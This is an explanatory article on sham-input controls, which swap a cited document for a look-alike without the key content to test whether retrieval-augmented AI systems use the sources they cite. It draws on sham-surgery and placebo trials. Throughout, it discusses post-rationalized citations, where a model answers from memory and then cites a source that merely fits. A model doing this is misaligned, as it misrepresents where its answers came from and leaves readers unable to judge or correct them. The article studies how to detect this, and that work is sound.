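# Sham-input controls: testing whether AI systems use the evidence they cite

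## What a citation claims and why support alone does not prove use

A sham-input control tests whether an AI system uses the evidence it cites. The tester replaces a cited source, such as a document or a search result, with a stand-in that looks the same but lacks the relevant content, then asks the question again. If the answer stays the same, something other than that content was enough to produce it. The test is useful because AI systems increasingly cite sources, and a source can support an answer without contributing to it.

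### Where an answer can come from

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Learning adjusts the model's parameters, which are internal numbers, often billions of them, and stores a good deal of factual knowledge there. This stored knowledge is the model's parametric memory. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, compared a model that has only this memory to a student in a closed-book exam, who must have memorized the material beforehand. A closed-book answer is therefore one that a model gives without documents or tools.

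The open-book alternative is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search finds documents relevant to the question and the model receives them as input when it writes its answer. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020). In that paper's system, a retriever compared the question with 21 million short Wikipedia passages and returned the closest matches, and a generator, a language model, wrote the answer from the question and those passages.

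A model given documents can still answer from its parametric memory. Lewis and colleagues noticed that their system sometimes gave the right answer when none of the retrieved passages contained it. The system could also draw on both sources within a single phrase. When it wrote the book title *The Sun Also Rises*, a passage seemed to matter for the start of the title, and the model could then finish it from memory.

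In newer systems the model also does the searching. An agent is a model that chooses its own searches and tool calls over several steps, where a tool is any outside program it can run, such as a search engine or a database. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek work this way. The model first decides whether its parametric memory is enough. If not, it writes search queries, often several, and revises them based on the results. It then writes a response using both the search results and its parametric memory, and links to some of the pages. The share of responses that involve a web search has been rising on all four platforms. So more and more people read answers that may come from the web or from the model's memory, with citations that usually point only to the web pages.

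### What a citation promises

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, call the citation marker "a promise about provenance", meaning that a reader who follows it will find where the sentence came from. This promise covers how the answer came about as well as what the document contains.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, separate the two parts. Citation correctness means that the cited document supports the statement. Citation faithfulness asks for more, and their definition has three conditions:

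1. The document is among those the model retrieved.
2. The document supports the claim that the statement makes.
3. The document causally affected that claim.

The cited statement can differ from the claim it expresses because models often attach a citation to a fragment. In an answer about penguins, the cited words may be just "tallest", while the full claim is that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world. The document has to support the full claim and to have influenced it.

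The first condition is easy to check against the search log. The second is citation correctness, so on this definition every faithful citation is correct, though many correct citations may be unfaithful. The third can also hold without the second, as when a model draws on a passage about a related matter, cites it, and makes a statement that the passage doesn't contain. The document influenced the statement, but the citation is still incorrect.

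The literature uses "faithfulness" inconsistently, sometimes to mean support. Wallat and colleagues point out that earlier work used "answer faithfulness" for what they call correctness. *InsightRAG* (2026) still uses the term this way. Its prompt for an automated judge calls the judge a "citation-faithfulness evaluator" but instructs it to decide only whether the cited paper supports the claim, which is correctness under the three-part definition.

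### The capital of Germany

Wallat and colleagues illustrate the difference with a question that any current model can answer closed-book. Someone asks for the capital of Germany. The search returns two documents. Document 1 contains the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin", and document 2 praises Berlin's night-life. The model answers that the capital is Berlin and cites both. Each citation could have come about in more than one way:

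| Cited document | How the citation came about | Does the document support the answer? | Did it affect the answer? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Document 1 | The model took "Berlin" from the document | Yes | Yes |
| Document 1 | The model had "Berlin" in memory and then found a document that agrees | Yes | No |
| Document 2 | The model had "Berlin" in memory and then found a document that contains the word | No | No |

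The last two rows are cases of post-rationalization, which means answering first and then attaching a source that seems to fit. Anyone who reads document 2 will catch the bad citation, since the document never mentions which city is the capital. The first two rows are hard to tell apart because their answers, citations and documents are identical.

Some systems post-rationalize by design. They write the whole answer before searching for documents to support it, or they answer with documents in view but choose the citations in a separate search afterwards. Wallat and colleagues regard the citations of both kinds of system as unfaithful because the system picks the source after making the claim. Other systems write the citations together with the answer. Those citations may be faithful but are not guaranteed to be, because the model may only be matching words between its answer and the documents.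 Wallat and colleagues tested for this by planting words from an answer in other documents. They also propose that a statement from parametric memory should either carry no citation or name "model memory" as its source.

### Why reading the source cannot settle the matter

The usual way to check a citation is an entailment check, in which a judge (a person or a second model) decides whether the statement follows from the source. These checks can be quite thorough. Under the instructions printed in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), the judge receives the question, one statement from the answer and a numbered list of documents. The judge must mark each document as supporting the statement fully, partially or not at all, and copy the supporting passages word for word.

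All of this is useful for catching document 2. But in the first two rows of the table, the judge would receive exactly the same material, and so has no basis for different verdicts. A more careful judge wouldn't help, nor would a human expert with more time to study document 1, because neither the source nor the statement records what happened while the model was writing.

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, call a source corroborative if it supports an output and contributive if it helped cause the output. A corroboration score depends only on the output and the source, so the same sources would corroborate the same sentence equally well if it came from a different model, even one that had never encountered them. A contribution score has to refer to a particular model, because the same sentence can have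 different causes in different models. Van Dort and Heuss (2026) make the same distinction in *How Do LLMs Cite?*. An entailment check addresses the question "Could this source support the claim?" but does not show whether the source caused the claim.

Evidence that a source supports a claim is easily mistaken for evidence that the model used the source. Amani and colleagues checked whether web pages entailed the claims in chatbot responses, and found many claims that matched a page the search had returned but the response had not cited. They describe these claims as relying on the uncited pages. But the entailment check shows only that the pages contained the claims, some of which the model may already have had in memory.

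Asking the model which documents it used does not prove that it used them, either. Wallat and colleagues treat a citation as a kind of self-explanation, an account that a model gives of its own output. The model's answer to a follow-up question is another self-explanation, and it too may not match what happened inside the model.

### Changing the input and watching the output

Answering a causal question requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Worledge and colleagues build this comparison into their definition of a contributive source. They are mostly concerned with training data, so they compare a model trained with the source to one trained without it. The source is contributive if the second model no longer makes the same claim; a change in wording alone doesn't count. Suppose a model gives the moon's diameter as "3,475 kilometers". A source is contributive if removing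 it changes the answer to "At least 3,000 kilometers", but not if the answer becomes "3,475,000 meters", which is the same claim.

Retraining a large model to test one source is too expensive to be practical. For documents that the model reads when it is asked the question, the same comparison takes only one more run. In the first run, the model *M* is given the question *q* and the set of documents *D*, and produces the answer *M*(*q*, *D*). The tester then replaces the cited document, which turns *D* into *D′*, and runs the model again to get *M*(*q*, *D′*). If the claim appears in the first answer but not the second, and rarely disappears when the tester repeats the first run unchanged, then replacing the document caused the change in the answer.

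In a simple example, someone asks an assistant when the town swimming pool closes on Sundays. The assistant opens the pool's web page, answers "6 p.m." and cites the page. A tester then asks the same question again, but gives the assistant a page with the same name, layout, prices and photographs and no Sunday closing time. Each condition of the experiment is called an arm. The real arm uses the original page, and the sham arm uses the altered one. The sham arm is the control, which shows what the assistant does when the closing time is missing and everything else stays the same. The altered page is called the sham input, after the sham surgery that doctors use to test operations.

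If the assistant now replies that the page gives no closing time, its first answer depended on the timetable. If it answers "6 p.m." again and cites the page again, the second citation is wrong and the first is in doubt. A third arm, with no page at all, would show whether the assistant still answers "6 p.m." That arm can't replace the sham, because it removes more than the timetable. The assistant also has less text to read and nothing to cite, and it may behave differently just because its search returned nothing.

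Swapping a retrieved item is one of several ways to test what role it played in producing the outcome. *CUE-R* (2026) proposes removing the item, replacing it with one that doesn't support the answer, or duplicating it.

If a swap changes the answer, that is good evidence that the answer depended on the document. An unchanged answer is weaker evidence of independence because it has several possible explanations. Wallat and colleagues note that when the relevant information in a cited document changes, a faithful model may still produce the same statement by drawing on another document or its memory. *DataTrace* (2026) and *GLoC-EHR* (2026) both name redundant evidence, such as other documents that carry the same fact, as a possible reason why an intervention has little effect. In the Berlin example, a model that took the answer from document 1 would very likely still answer "Berlin" without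 it. An unchanged answer therefore shows that the model didn't need the document, which is weaker than showing that it didn't use it.

Van Dort and Heuss raise a more basic objection, that faithfulness "is not observable from input-output behavior alone", since a model can produce identical text from a document or from memory. They conclude that researchers have to examine the model's internal computation. They are right about any single answer, but it is less clear that they are right about a pair of answers to inputs that differ in one respect. Their own work starts from such pairs, running each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. The outputs still can't show how a document had its effect. A document might make an answer more likely just by containing a familiar name, and from the outputs alone this can look much like reading.

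### Why use matters to a reader

Even when an answer is right and the cited document supports it, its origin matters, partly because facts change. Lewis and colleagues described an advantage of RAG: replacing the documents updates the system's answers without new training. Parametric memory lacks this advantage. Roberts and colleagues noted that their approach gave no explicit way to update or remove a particular piece of knowledge. But RAG has the advantage only to the extent that its answers depend on the documents. Van Dort and Heuss give the example of a medical system that recalls an answer about drug interactions from its training and cites a document that happens to confirm it. This does no harm at the time. If a later edition of the document corrects the advice, a system that uses the document will pass on the correction, but one that answers from memory may repeat the old advice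 and cite the new edition.

The other reason use matters is that it affects how errors can be corrected. Worledge and colleagues observe that checking an output against outside sources does little to explain why the model produced it, which leaves few means of correcting the model when the output is wrong. Fixing or withdrawing a cited document can correct a wrong answer if the citation is faithful, but may change nothing if it is post-rationalized, because the mistake is in the model's parameters. Wallat and colleagues add that readers who know an answer came from a document can judge the answer by that document's credibility, which they can't do if the model cited the document without using it.

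An answer can depend on its source and still be false. A model that faithfully reports a false statement from a document will give a false answer with a proper citation, while a model that ignores its documents may well be right. Suppose the pool's web page misprints the Sunday closing time as 6 a.m. An assistant that answers "6 p.m." from memory and cites the page serves the swimmer better than one that copies the misprint, even though its answer didn't come from the page.

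## Choosing what the sham input leaves out

In the swimming pool example, the sham page lacked only the Sunday closing time. The tester could instead have removed every opening time, or swapped in a page about the town library. All three pages would be sham inputs, but each would test something different, because the comparison shows the effect of whatever the sham leaves out. Surgeons who run sham-controlled trials face the same choice, because an operation has many parts and in theory only one or two of them heal the patient.

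### An operation without its active part

Subacromial decompression is a keyhole operation for shoulder pain. The theory is that a bone spur or soft tissue under the tip of the shoulder blade presses on the tendons below when the arm moves, so removing the spur and the tissue should relieve the pain. Surgeons in England performed 2,523 of these operations in 2000 and 21,355 in 2010, although nobody had compared the operation with a sham.

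*Arthroscopic subacromial decompression for subacromial shoulder pain (CSAW)* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2018) made that comparison by randomly assigning 313 patients to three arms. In the first arm, surgeons performed the full operation. In the sham arm, they put the patient under general anaesthetic, inserted a camera, and inspected and rinsed the joint. They also cut the skin where the other instruments normally go in, but put nothing through the cut and removed no tissue. Patients in the third arm had no treatment, only an appointment with a specialist after three months. Patients who had surgery did not know which version they had received.

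Six months after assignment, the patients filled in a questionnaire on pain and function, scored from 0 (worst) to 48 (best). The gains below come from subtracting the group averages, so they are approximate.

| Arm | Average score at the start | Average score at six months | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full operation | 25.2 | 32.7 | 7.5 |
| Sham operation | 26.7 | 34.2 | 7.5 |
| No treatment | 25.5 | 29.4 | 3.9 |

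After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that the full operation did 1.3 points worse than the sham, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.9 points worse to 1.3 points better. Even a 1.3-point advantage would be well below the 4.5 points they had chosen in advance as a difference worth detecting.

A serious weakness of the trial was that by six months, 42% of the sham arm and 23% of the full-surgery arm had not had their assigned treatment, in some cases because they got better while waiting. But the patients who did have it showed the same pattern, averaging 35.5 after the sham and 34.7 after the full operation. *Arthroscopic subacromial decompression versus placebo surgery for subacromial pain syndrome* (Kanto, Bäck and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from a Finnish trial of the same operation that followed patients for ten years. On a 100-point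 pain scale, the sham and full-operation groups differed by 1.5 points at rest and 3.2 points when moving the arm, both less than the 15-point difference that would have mattered to patients.

### What each arm isolates

Comparing the full operation with the sham isolates the effect of removing bone and soft tissue, which in CSAW had no measurable effect. Comparing the sham with no treatment covers everything else about having an operation: the anaesthetic, the rinsing of the joint, the rest afterwards and the patient's expectations. In CSAW it also covers physiotherapy, because patients in both surgical arms had one to four sessions and untreated patients had none. The untreated arm shows how a painful shoulder changes without treatment.

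A trial with only the surgery and sham arms would have missed part of this. *Further considerations for placebo controls in surgical trials* (Campbell, Beard and colleagues, 2023) describes two situations that would look the same in such a trial. In one, surgery and sham are equally good and both beat no treatment. In the other, all three arms do equally well. The supposed active part is useless in both situations, but having an operation helps patients only in the first, whatever the mechanism.

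The same ambiguity arises with documents. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly with real documents and 80% with shams. If it also scores 80% with no documents, the documents don't improve its accuracy. If it scores 55% with no documents, having documents helps a great deal, but not because of the content the tester removed.

### Why the sham arm's improvement is not the placebo effect

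In CSAW, patients who had the sham operation gained 7.5 points, while untreated patients gained 3.9. The placebo effect is only the part of the sham group's gain that comes from psychological processes connected with receiving a treatment, such as expecting to get better, although the term is commonly used for the whole gain.

Some of that gain is natural recovery, and some is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones. Pain goes up and down, and people tend to see a doctor and enter a trial when it is at its worst, so their next measurement will probably be better with or without treatment.

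Krogsbøll, Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche (2009), in *Spontaneous improvement in randomised clinical trials*, measured how much patients improve without treatment. They combined 37 trials of psychological, physical and drug treatments, each with a no-treatment, a placebo and an active-treatment arm. To compare results across different scales, they divided each change by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients vary. Patients improved by 0.24 standard deviations with no treatment, 0.44 with placebo and 1.01 with the active treatment. More than half of the improvement in the placebo arms would therefore have happened anyway. They also searched the *BMJ*'s website for the phrase "placebo effect" and found that 90% of the articles used it wrongly.

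The best evidence on surgery comes from *Use of Placebo and Nonoperative Control Groups in Surgical Trials* (Karjalainen, Heikkinen and colleagues, 2022), an analysis of 100 trials. Patients improved by 0.74 units after sham surgery, about two-thirds as much as after the real operation. But in the three trials with both a sham arm and a no-surgery arm, the sham patients did only 0.13 units better than those who had no surgery. This suggests that most of the improvement after sham surgery is not a placebo effect.

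There are only three trials, and the confidence interval runs from −0.26 to 0.51. In CSAW, one of the three, untreated patients gained only a little over half as much as the sham arm. The difference includes the effect of physiotherapy and perhaps of disappointment among patients who knew they were getting no treatment, so it isn't all placebo effect.

Karjalainen and colleagues also had indirect evidence. If operations had a large placebo effect, surgery should look much better in trials without a sham than in trials with one. Across 15 combinations of operation and condition, the two kinds of trial differed by only 0.09 units on average. Vertebroplasty, in which doctors inject cement into a fractured vertebra, was an exception. Its benefit looked about 1.0 unit larger in trials without a sham, possibly because researchers measured it only a month after the procedure. So the conclusion holds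 for surgery on average, but it would be risky to assume it for any particular operation.

Anyone testing documents can make the same mistake. A model that scores 58% with sham documents might have scored 55% with no documents, so the shams would account for 3 of those 58 points.

### Five steps for building a sham

Cousins, Blencowe and colleagues (2020) drew on 96 published trials to develop DITTO (deconstruct, identify, take out, think and optimise), a procedure for designing sham operations, in *Optimizing the design of invasive placebo interventions in randomized controlled trials*. Their worked example is the removal of the appendix, which some doctors think may alter the course of ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease. All five steps can also be applied to a retrieved document, though some fit better than others.

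Deconstructing a treatment means listing everything in it. For the appendix operation, the list runs from the anaesthetic to the dressings and includes accompanying treatments such as antibiotics. The pool page consists of a title, a web address, a date, a layout, prices, directions and a table of opening hours. The list should also include what reaches the model along with the page, such as the instruction to answer from the documents, the page's position in the search results and the other pages in those results.

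The tester then identifies the critical element, the part that supposedly produces the benefit. For the appendix operation, this is the removal of the appendix. For a document, it depends on the question, so one page may need several shams. On a swimming pool's page, the critical element is the Sunday closing time if someone asks when the pool closes on Sunday, and the price list if someone asks what a swim costs.

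Sometimes no single part is critical. *Considerations and Methods for Placebo Controls in Surgical Trials* (the ASPIRE guidance), by Beard, Campbell and colleagues, warns that this can happen when an operation works through several parts at once. It also happens with documents. A *CUE-R* experiment used 51 questions for which the search had returned two supporting passages. On a scale from 0 to 1, removing one passage lowered the answers' word overlap with the correct answer by about 0.2 on average, and removing both lowered it by 0.49. For seven of the questions, the model could do without either passage alone, but not without both. One of these asked about a book series, and articles on *Animorphs* and *The Hork-Bajir Chronicles* each contained enough to identify it. A tester who removed one article at a time would have concluded that neither mattered.

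Taking out the critical element usually means taking out more than one thing. In the sham appendix operation, the surgeon makes the incisions and finds the appendix, but doesn't remove it or carry out the steps that only prepare for its removal, such as closing off its artery. The pool page might include a note that last entry on Sundays is at 5.15 p.m., 45 minutes before closing. If the tester deletes 6 p.m. from the timetable but leaves the note, a model can still work out the closing time. Deletion can also leave an obvious gap, such as an empty cell next to "Sunday", so it may be better to replace the whole row with one about another day, such as a public holiday.

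The fourth step is to consider risk, feasibility and the purpose of the sham. In surgery, risk can be decisive because sham patients face the dangers of an anaesthetic and a wound without the expected benefit. Campbell and colleagues recommend working out how closely the sham must resemble the operation to answer the research question, then deciding whether the risk at that level is acceptable. They consider it unethical to make the sham safer by making it too crude to give a sound answer.

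Sham documents avoid most of the risks of sham surgery, such as infection. If the test runs in a live service, though, a customer might read an answer based on a sham page and arrive at a closed pool. Feasibility is the bigger problem, because someone has to write the shams and check that each one leaves out the answer, perhaps for hundreds of questions.

How much of this work is worthwhile depends on the tester's purpose. If the tester only wants to know whether search improves the answers, a comparison with no documents is enough. Testing whether an answer came from the timetable requires a sham that matches the original page in everything except the timetable.

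The last step is to make the imitation convincing enough that people can't tell which arm they are in. Of the 96 trials, 78 reported at least one technique for this. In a trial of knee surgery, the team splashed salt water so that sham patients would hear what sounded like a joint being rinsed. In another knee trial, a hanging drape hid the operation from the patient, and the monitors faced away. In 26 trials, sham patients stayed in the procedure or recovery room for as long as the real treatment required. A sham document similarly needs a plausible title, date and length, and a file name that doesn't reveal it as a sham, as "sham_12" would.

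### How much to leave out

The ASPIRE guidance uses the word "fidelity" for how closely a sham resembles the real operation. On the scale Beard and colleagues describe for the shoulder operation, a minimum-fidelity sham consists of skin cuts alone, a low-fidelity sham adds the camera, and a high-fidelity sham is the complete operation except for the removal of bone.

A sham that more closely resembles the real treatment is not automatically better. Before CSAW, one trial compared the full shoulder operation with removal of soft tissue alone and found no difference. This counted against removing the bone, but could not show whether removing the soft tissue helped, because surgeons had removed it in both groups. The CSAW sham left both bone and soft tissue in place, so the trial tested the two removals together. If the full operation had done better than the sham, CSAW could not have shown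 which removal was responsible.

The choices for documents range from changing nothing to inserting a false answer. The table lists the main ones, with the comparison that makes each informative.

| Arm | What the model receives | Compare with | What the difference estimates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rerun | The same question and real documents again | The first real run | The noise floor: how often answers change when nothing else does |
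| No evidence | The question alone | Real documents | The total effect of supplying documents |
| Random documents | Documents retrieved for some other question | No evidence | The effect of having any documents at all |
| Matched off-topic text | Text on another subject, with the length and format of the real documents | Random documents | The effect of length and format |
| On-topic text without the answer | The real documents, or similar ones, minus the critical element | Matched off-topic text | The effect of the topic |
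| On-topic text without the answer | As above | Real documents | The effect of the answer-bearing content |
| Harmless paraphrase | The same facts in different words | Real documents | Sensitivity to wording |
| Counterfactual edit | The real documents with the answer changed to a preselected wrong one, called the foil | Real documents | Whether the answer follows the content when the content changes |

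The rerun and the paraphrase are checks on the other arms. If answers change as often after a harmless paraphrase as after removing the critical element, the model may just be sensitive to any editing, and the removal shows little about whether it uses the content.

A counterfactual edit can provide stronger evidence than a sham. If the tester changes the closing time on the pool page from 6 p.m. to 4 p.m. and the assistant answers "4 p.m.", it is unlikely to have had that answer in memory. With a sham, the tester sees only that the assistant no longer gives the correct answer, which could also happen because the page looks odd. But the result of an edit is ambiguous if the assistant still answers "6 p.m.", because it may have ignored the page, or read it and rejected a time that conflicted with its memory. A sham avoids this conflict because it contains no alternative answer.

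### Splitting a gain into two parts

Suppose the town's assistant answers 200 questions about pools, libraries and other public facilities. With no pages, it gets 110 right (55%). With on-topic shams, it gets 116 right (58%), and with the real pages 160 (80%). Call these scores *N*, *S* and *R*. The total gain from the pages then splits in two:

*R* − *N* = (*S* − *N*) + (*R* − *S*)

80 − 55 = (58 − 55) + (80 − 58)

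25 = 3 + 22

Of the 25 points, 3 come from everything the sham shares with the real page, and 22 come from the content the sham lacks.

The two parts add up to the total whatever the sham is, so the sum is no evidence that the sham was a good one. If the shams still listed Saturday's hours, the assistant could sometimes guess Sunday's from them. Those correct guesses would count towards the surroundings part, although most people would say they came from the page's content. A tester who removed all the opening hours would measure a smaller surroundings part and a larger content part for the same assistant.

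The 3 points may also combine two opposite effects. Suppose another arm, using matched off-topic text, scores 52%. Adding irrelevant text then lowers the assistant's score by 3 points, perhaps by distracting it, and putting the text on topic raises the score by 6, perhaps by helping the assistant recall relevant information from its training.

Instructions can change the split. An assistant told to answer only from the pages may reply to a sham that the page gives no closing time. This is good behaviour, but a scoring system that accepts only the correct answer will mark it wrong. The sham score might then fall to 20%, which would make the split −35 points for surroundings and +60 for content. Refusals are therefore worth counting separately from wrong answers.

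The 22 points don't measure the share of answers that used the pages, because the assistant may have read the page even for some of the 110 questions it could answer without one. The rise from 110 to 116 could mean that the shams helped with six questions, or that they helped with 20 and hurt with 14. A difference of six in 200 could also be chance.

### Where a model differs from a patient

A tester can check which of these happened by giving the same model the same question in every arm and comparing its answers. Each patient in CSAW could be in only one arm, so the researchers needed about 100 people per arm and had to rely on random assignment to make the groups alike.

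This works because nothing carries over from one arm to the next. A sham operation leaves a patient with scars and a memory of it, but a language model's parameters do not change when it answers a question, so every new conversation starts from the same state. The tester has to turn off any feature that stores information between conversations and use the same version of the model throughout. Questions also don't drop out of the test, as patients did in CSAW while they waited for surgery.

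Models also have no natural recovery, so the no-evidence arm measures only the closed-book score. Regression to the mean can still occur, however, if the tester selects questions by their results. For example, say a model gets each question in a group right seven times in ten. The tester asks each question once with the real documents, keeps the ones answered correctly, and asks those again with the shams. About three in ten of the second answers would have been wrong even with the real documents. Without an arm that repeats the questions with the real documents, the tester would attribute these losses to the missing content.

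### What document swaps have found

*Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports an early three-arm comparison. The models are long out of date, but the results show clearly how surroundings and content can affect different things. The models wrote paragraph-length answers to 271 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They answered each question with no documents, with random documents, and with each of several sets of relevant documents. The random documents were ones that WebGPT, a model trained to search the web, had found for a different question in the set. The table shows the results for GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time. The last column gives the share of answer sentences that the relevant documents supported, according to an automated judge.

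| Documents given to GPT-3.5 | Average length of answer | Sentences supported by the relevant documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 219 words | 34% |
| Random | 183 words | 34% |
| Relevant, found by WebGPT | 185 words | 74% |

GPT-3.5 gave shorter answers when it received documents, by about the same amount whether or not they were relevant to the question. The change in length therefore came from the presence of documents rather than their content. Support rose only with relevant documents, so that effect came from the content. The wording also changed mainly with the content. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts a text, was 6.1 with no documents, 6.8 with random ones and 11.6 with relevant ones. A tester who compared only relevant documents with none would have seen all three changes and could easily have attributed them all to the content.

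The first row also illustrates why a document's support for a sentence does not prove that the model used the document. GPT-3.5 never received those documents, yet 34% of its sentences passed a check against them. Human annotators, who read answers to 100 of the questions, were stricter but still found full support for 22% of the sentences.

The effect of adding documents, even random ones, varies between models. Alpaca, a smaller model, wrote 113 words on average with no documents, 121 with random ones and 145 with the relevant documents from WebGPT. Its answers got longer with documents, while GPT-3.5's got shorter, and the random documents had little effect on Alpaca. Chen and colleagues also contrast their results with a 2021 study by Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, in which random and relevant documents made no difference to the answers of smaller models. One explanation they offer is that many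 of the test questions were in those models' training data, so the models were answering from memory.

For each question in *CUE-R*, a keyword search gave the model five passages, and the researchers removed, replaced or duplicated one of them. They preferably chose a passage that the model had reported using and that came from an article known to contain a supporting fact. The questions came from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, two collections in which answering usually takes facts from more than one article. The models were Qwen-3 8B, a small model that anyone can download, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The table gives the share of correct answers.

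| Condition | Qwen-3 8B, HotpotQA (200 questions) | Qwen-3 8B, 2WikiMultihopQA (100 questions) | GPT-5.2, HotpotQA (100 questions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original passages | 0.585 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Target removed | 0.285 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Target replaced | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Target duplicated | 0.585 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

Removing the target did almost the same damage as replacing it with another passage. Duplicating the target, which made the input longer without taking anything away, did little or no damage. These results suggest that the damage came mostly from losing the target's content, not from changing the amount of text.

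In a separate run on 200 HotpotQA questions, Qwen-3 8B received no passages. It answered 22% of the questions correctly, compared with 58% with retrieval. This confirms that the passages were useful, but the instructions also differed between the two conditions. The model was told to use only what it was given when it had retrieval, and to answer from its own knowledge when it did not.

The first of these instructions also affects the removal results. One question was about the population of the county that contains Brown State Fishing Lake. With all five passages, the model correctly answered 9,984. Without the passage on Brown County, Kansas, it answered "Unknown". It may have been unable to give the figure without the passage, or it may have been able to but followed that instruction.

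The scores of 0.22, 0.27 and 0.585 should not be treated as no-evidence, sham and real arms and used to split the gain as in the 200-question example. The replacement condition kept four of the five original passages, and some of those may have helped with the answer. GPT-5.2's score of 0.48 after removal is hard to interpret for the same reason. The model may have used the remaining passages or its memory, and there is no way to tell which without a zero-retrieval run for GPT-5.2.

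*CUE-R* also tested whether the choice of replacement matters. For about 99 HotpotQA questions, it replaced one of the five passages given to Qwen-3 8B with a random passage, one similar to the question or one similar to the target. The model scored 0.354 with each replacement. This is only weak evidence that a crude sham works as well as a careful one, because the other four passages stayed the same. Replacing all five might produce larger differences between off-topic and on-topic shams. The experiments did not include paraphrases or contradictory passages. According to the paper, each swap also changed the input's length and how the model's attention was spread over it, as well as its content.

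## Matching the sham to the real input

The swaps in *CUE-R* changed the length of the input as well as its content, so either could have changed the answer. The remedy is to match the sham to the real document in everything except the content under test. Drug trials have a similar problem, because most drugs have effects besides treating the disease.

### Why an inert pill can fail as a control

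An ordinary placebo pill looks and tastes like the drug but lacks its active ingredient. That is enough if the drug has no noticeable side effects. But if the drug causes a dry mouth, patients can guess which pill they have by whether their mouths go dry. This is called functional unblinding. It can make a useless drug look useful if patients who think they are taking the drug report less pain.

An active placebo imitates a drug's side effects without treating the disease. In *Active placebo control groups of pharmacological interventions were rarely used*, Jensen, Bielefeldt and Hróbjartsson (2017) argued that researchers should seriously consider using active placebos. It is less clear whether these placebos change a trial's result.

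Cochrane's *Do treatment effects in randomised trials differ when using active placebo* (2023) covers 21 trials, with 1,462 participants, that included both an active placebo and an ordinary one. If believing that one has the drug helps, patients on the active placebo should do better than patients on the ordinary one. In the 14 trials of the main analysis, they did better by only 0.08 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.20 better to 0.04 worse. In the five trials with a low risk of bias, the advantage was 0.24 and the interval excluded zero. Those five were not typical clinical trials, so the result may not apply to ordinary patients.

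Laursen, Broager and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of active placebo controls on estimated drug effects in randomized trials*, made a less direct comparison. They collected 123 meta-analyses, covering 1,698 trials, in which some trials of a treatment used an active placebo and others an ordinary one. They then compared the drugs' odds ratios, which measure how much a drug changes the odds of a good outcome, between the two kinds of trial. A ratio of odds ratios below 1 would mean that drugs look better against an ordinary placebo. Based on 727 of the trials, the ratio was 0.98 (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.24). The type of placebo therefore made almost no difference on average, but the data are compatible with ordinary placebos exaggerating the benefit by 23% or underestimating it by 24%.

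The ratio also varies widely around the average. The prediction interval, which estimates where the ratio would fall in a new meta-analysis, runs from 0.33 to 2.92. Laursen and colleagues looked for circumstances that would explain the variation and found none.

It is still unclear how closely a sham document has to match the real one. In a drug trial, a mismatched placebo is a problem mostly because it can change what patients and staff believe. A model may also detect a fake page, but even if it doesn't, a difference in the text's length or position can change its answer. Testers can measure such effects directly by changing one feature at a time.

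### What to match

If the sham differs from the real page in anything besides the missing content, the effect of that difference can be mistaken for an effect of the missing content. The examples in the table come from the swimming pool page.

| Feature | A mismatch | What it can mimic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | The sham is a quarter as long as the real page | A gain or loss that really comes from having less text to read |
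| Format | A paragraph replaces the timetable | Loss of the closing time, when the model just reads tables better |
| Position | The real page came last, right before the question, and the sham is in the middle | Loss of content, when the model just pays less attention to the middle |
| Style | A language model wrote the sham and a person wrote the page | Loss of content, when the model or the search system responds to the style |
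| Topic | The sham is about the library | Use of the timetable, when any text about the pool would have jogged the model's memory |
| Answer-like details | The sham contains no times at all | Use of the timetable, when the model would have repeated any time it saw |

A document's position in the prompt can greatly affect accuracy. In *The Powerless Noise*, Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, one document that contained the answer and ten random Wikipedia passages. The model answered 55.9% of questions correctly when the useful document came right before the question, 36.9% when it was in the middle and 33.9% when it was farthest away. A tester who moved a document while replacing it could easily mistake the effect of its position for the effect of its content.

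Style is difficult to separate from length. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) examines search systems that favour machine-written passages. In its test collection, the machine-written versions were generally shorter than the human originals, so a preference for them might have been a preference for short passages. The researchers had to produce a third version of every passage, longer but with the same meaning. Shams written by a language model are likely to have the same problem. It matters most when a search has to find the sham, since a different style or length could change its rank.

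An on-topic sham is a fairer comparison for the content than an off-topic one, but it is also more likely to lower the model's score by itself. *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which irrelevant text misled models most when it closely resembled the target. The Llama 2 results fit this. The model scored 56.5% with the useful document alone. Adding ten random passages hardly changed the score, but adding ten passages that resembled the question and lacked the answer lowered it to 37.1%.

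### Building a matched sham

The easiest way to match style and format is to use real text of the same kind. Mahadi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?*, did this with multiple-choice questions about the law of Bangladesh. Each of their 150 questions came with five sections from one act, including the governing section, which settled the answer. For the sham, they replaced the governing section with another section of the same act, so the model still received five sections of genuine law on a related subject.

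They tested six small models and counted a question as correct only if the model chose the right option in all four answer orders. Supplying the law helped five of the models. The table splits each gain into the part that the sham also produced and the part that required the governing section.

| Model | No law | Sham | Real law | Gain from surroundings | Gain from governing section |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
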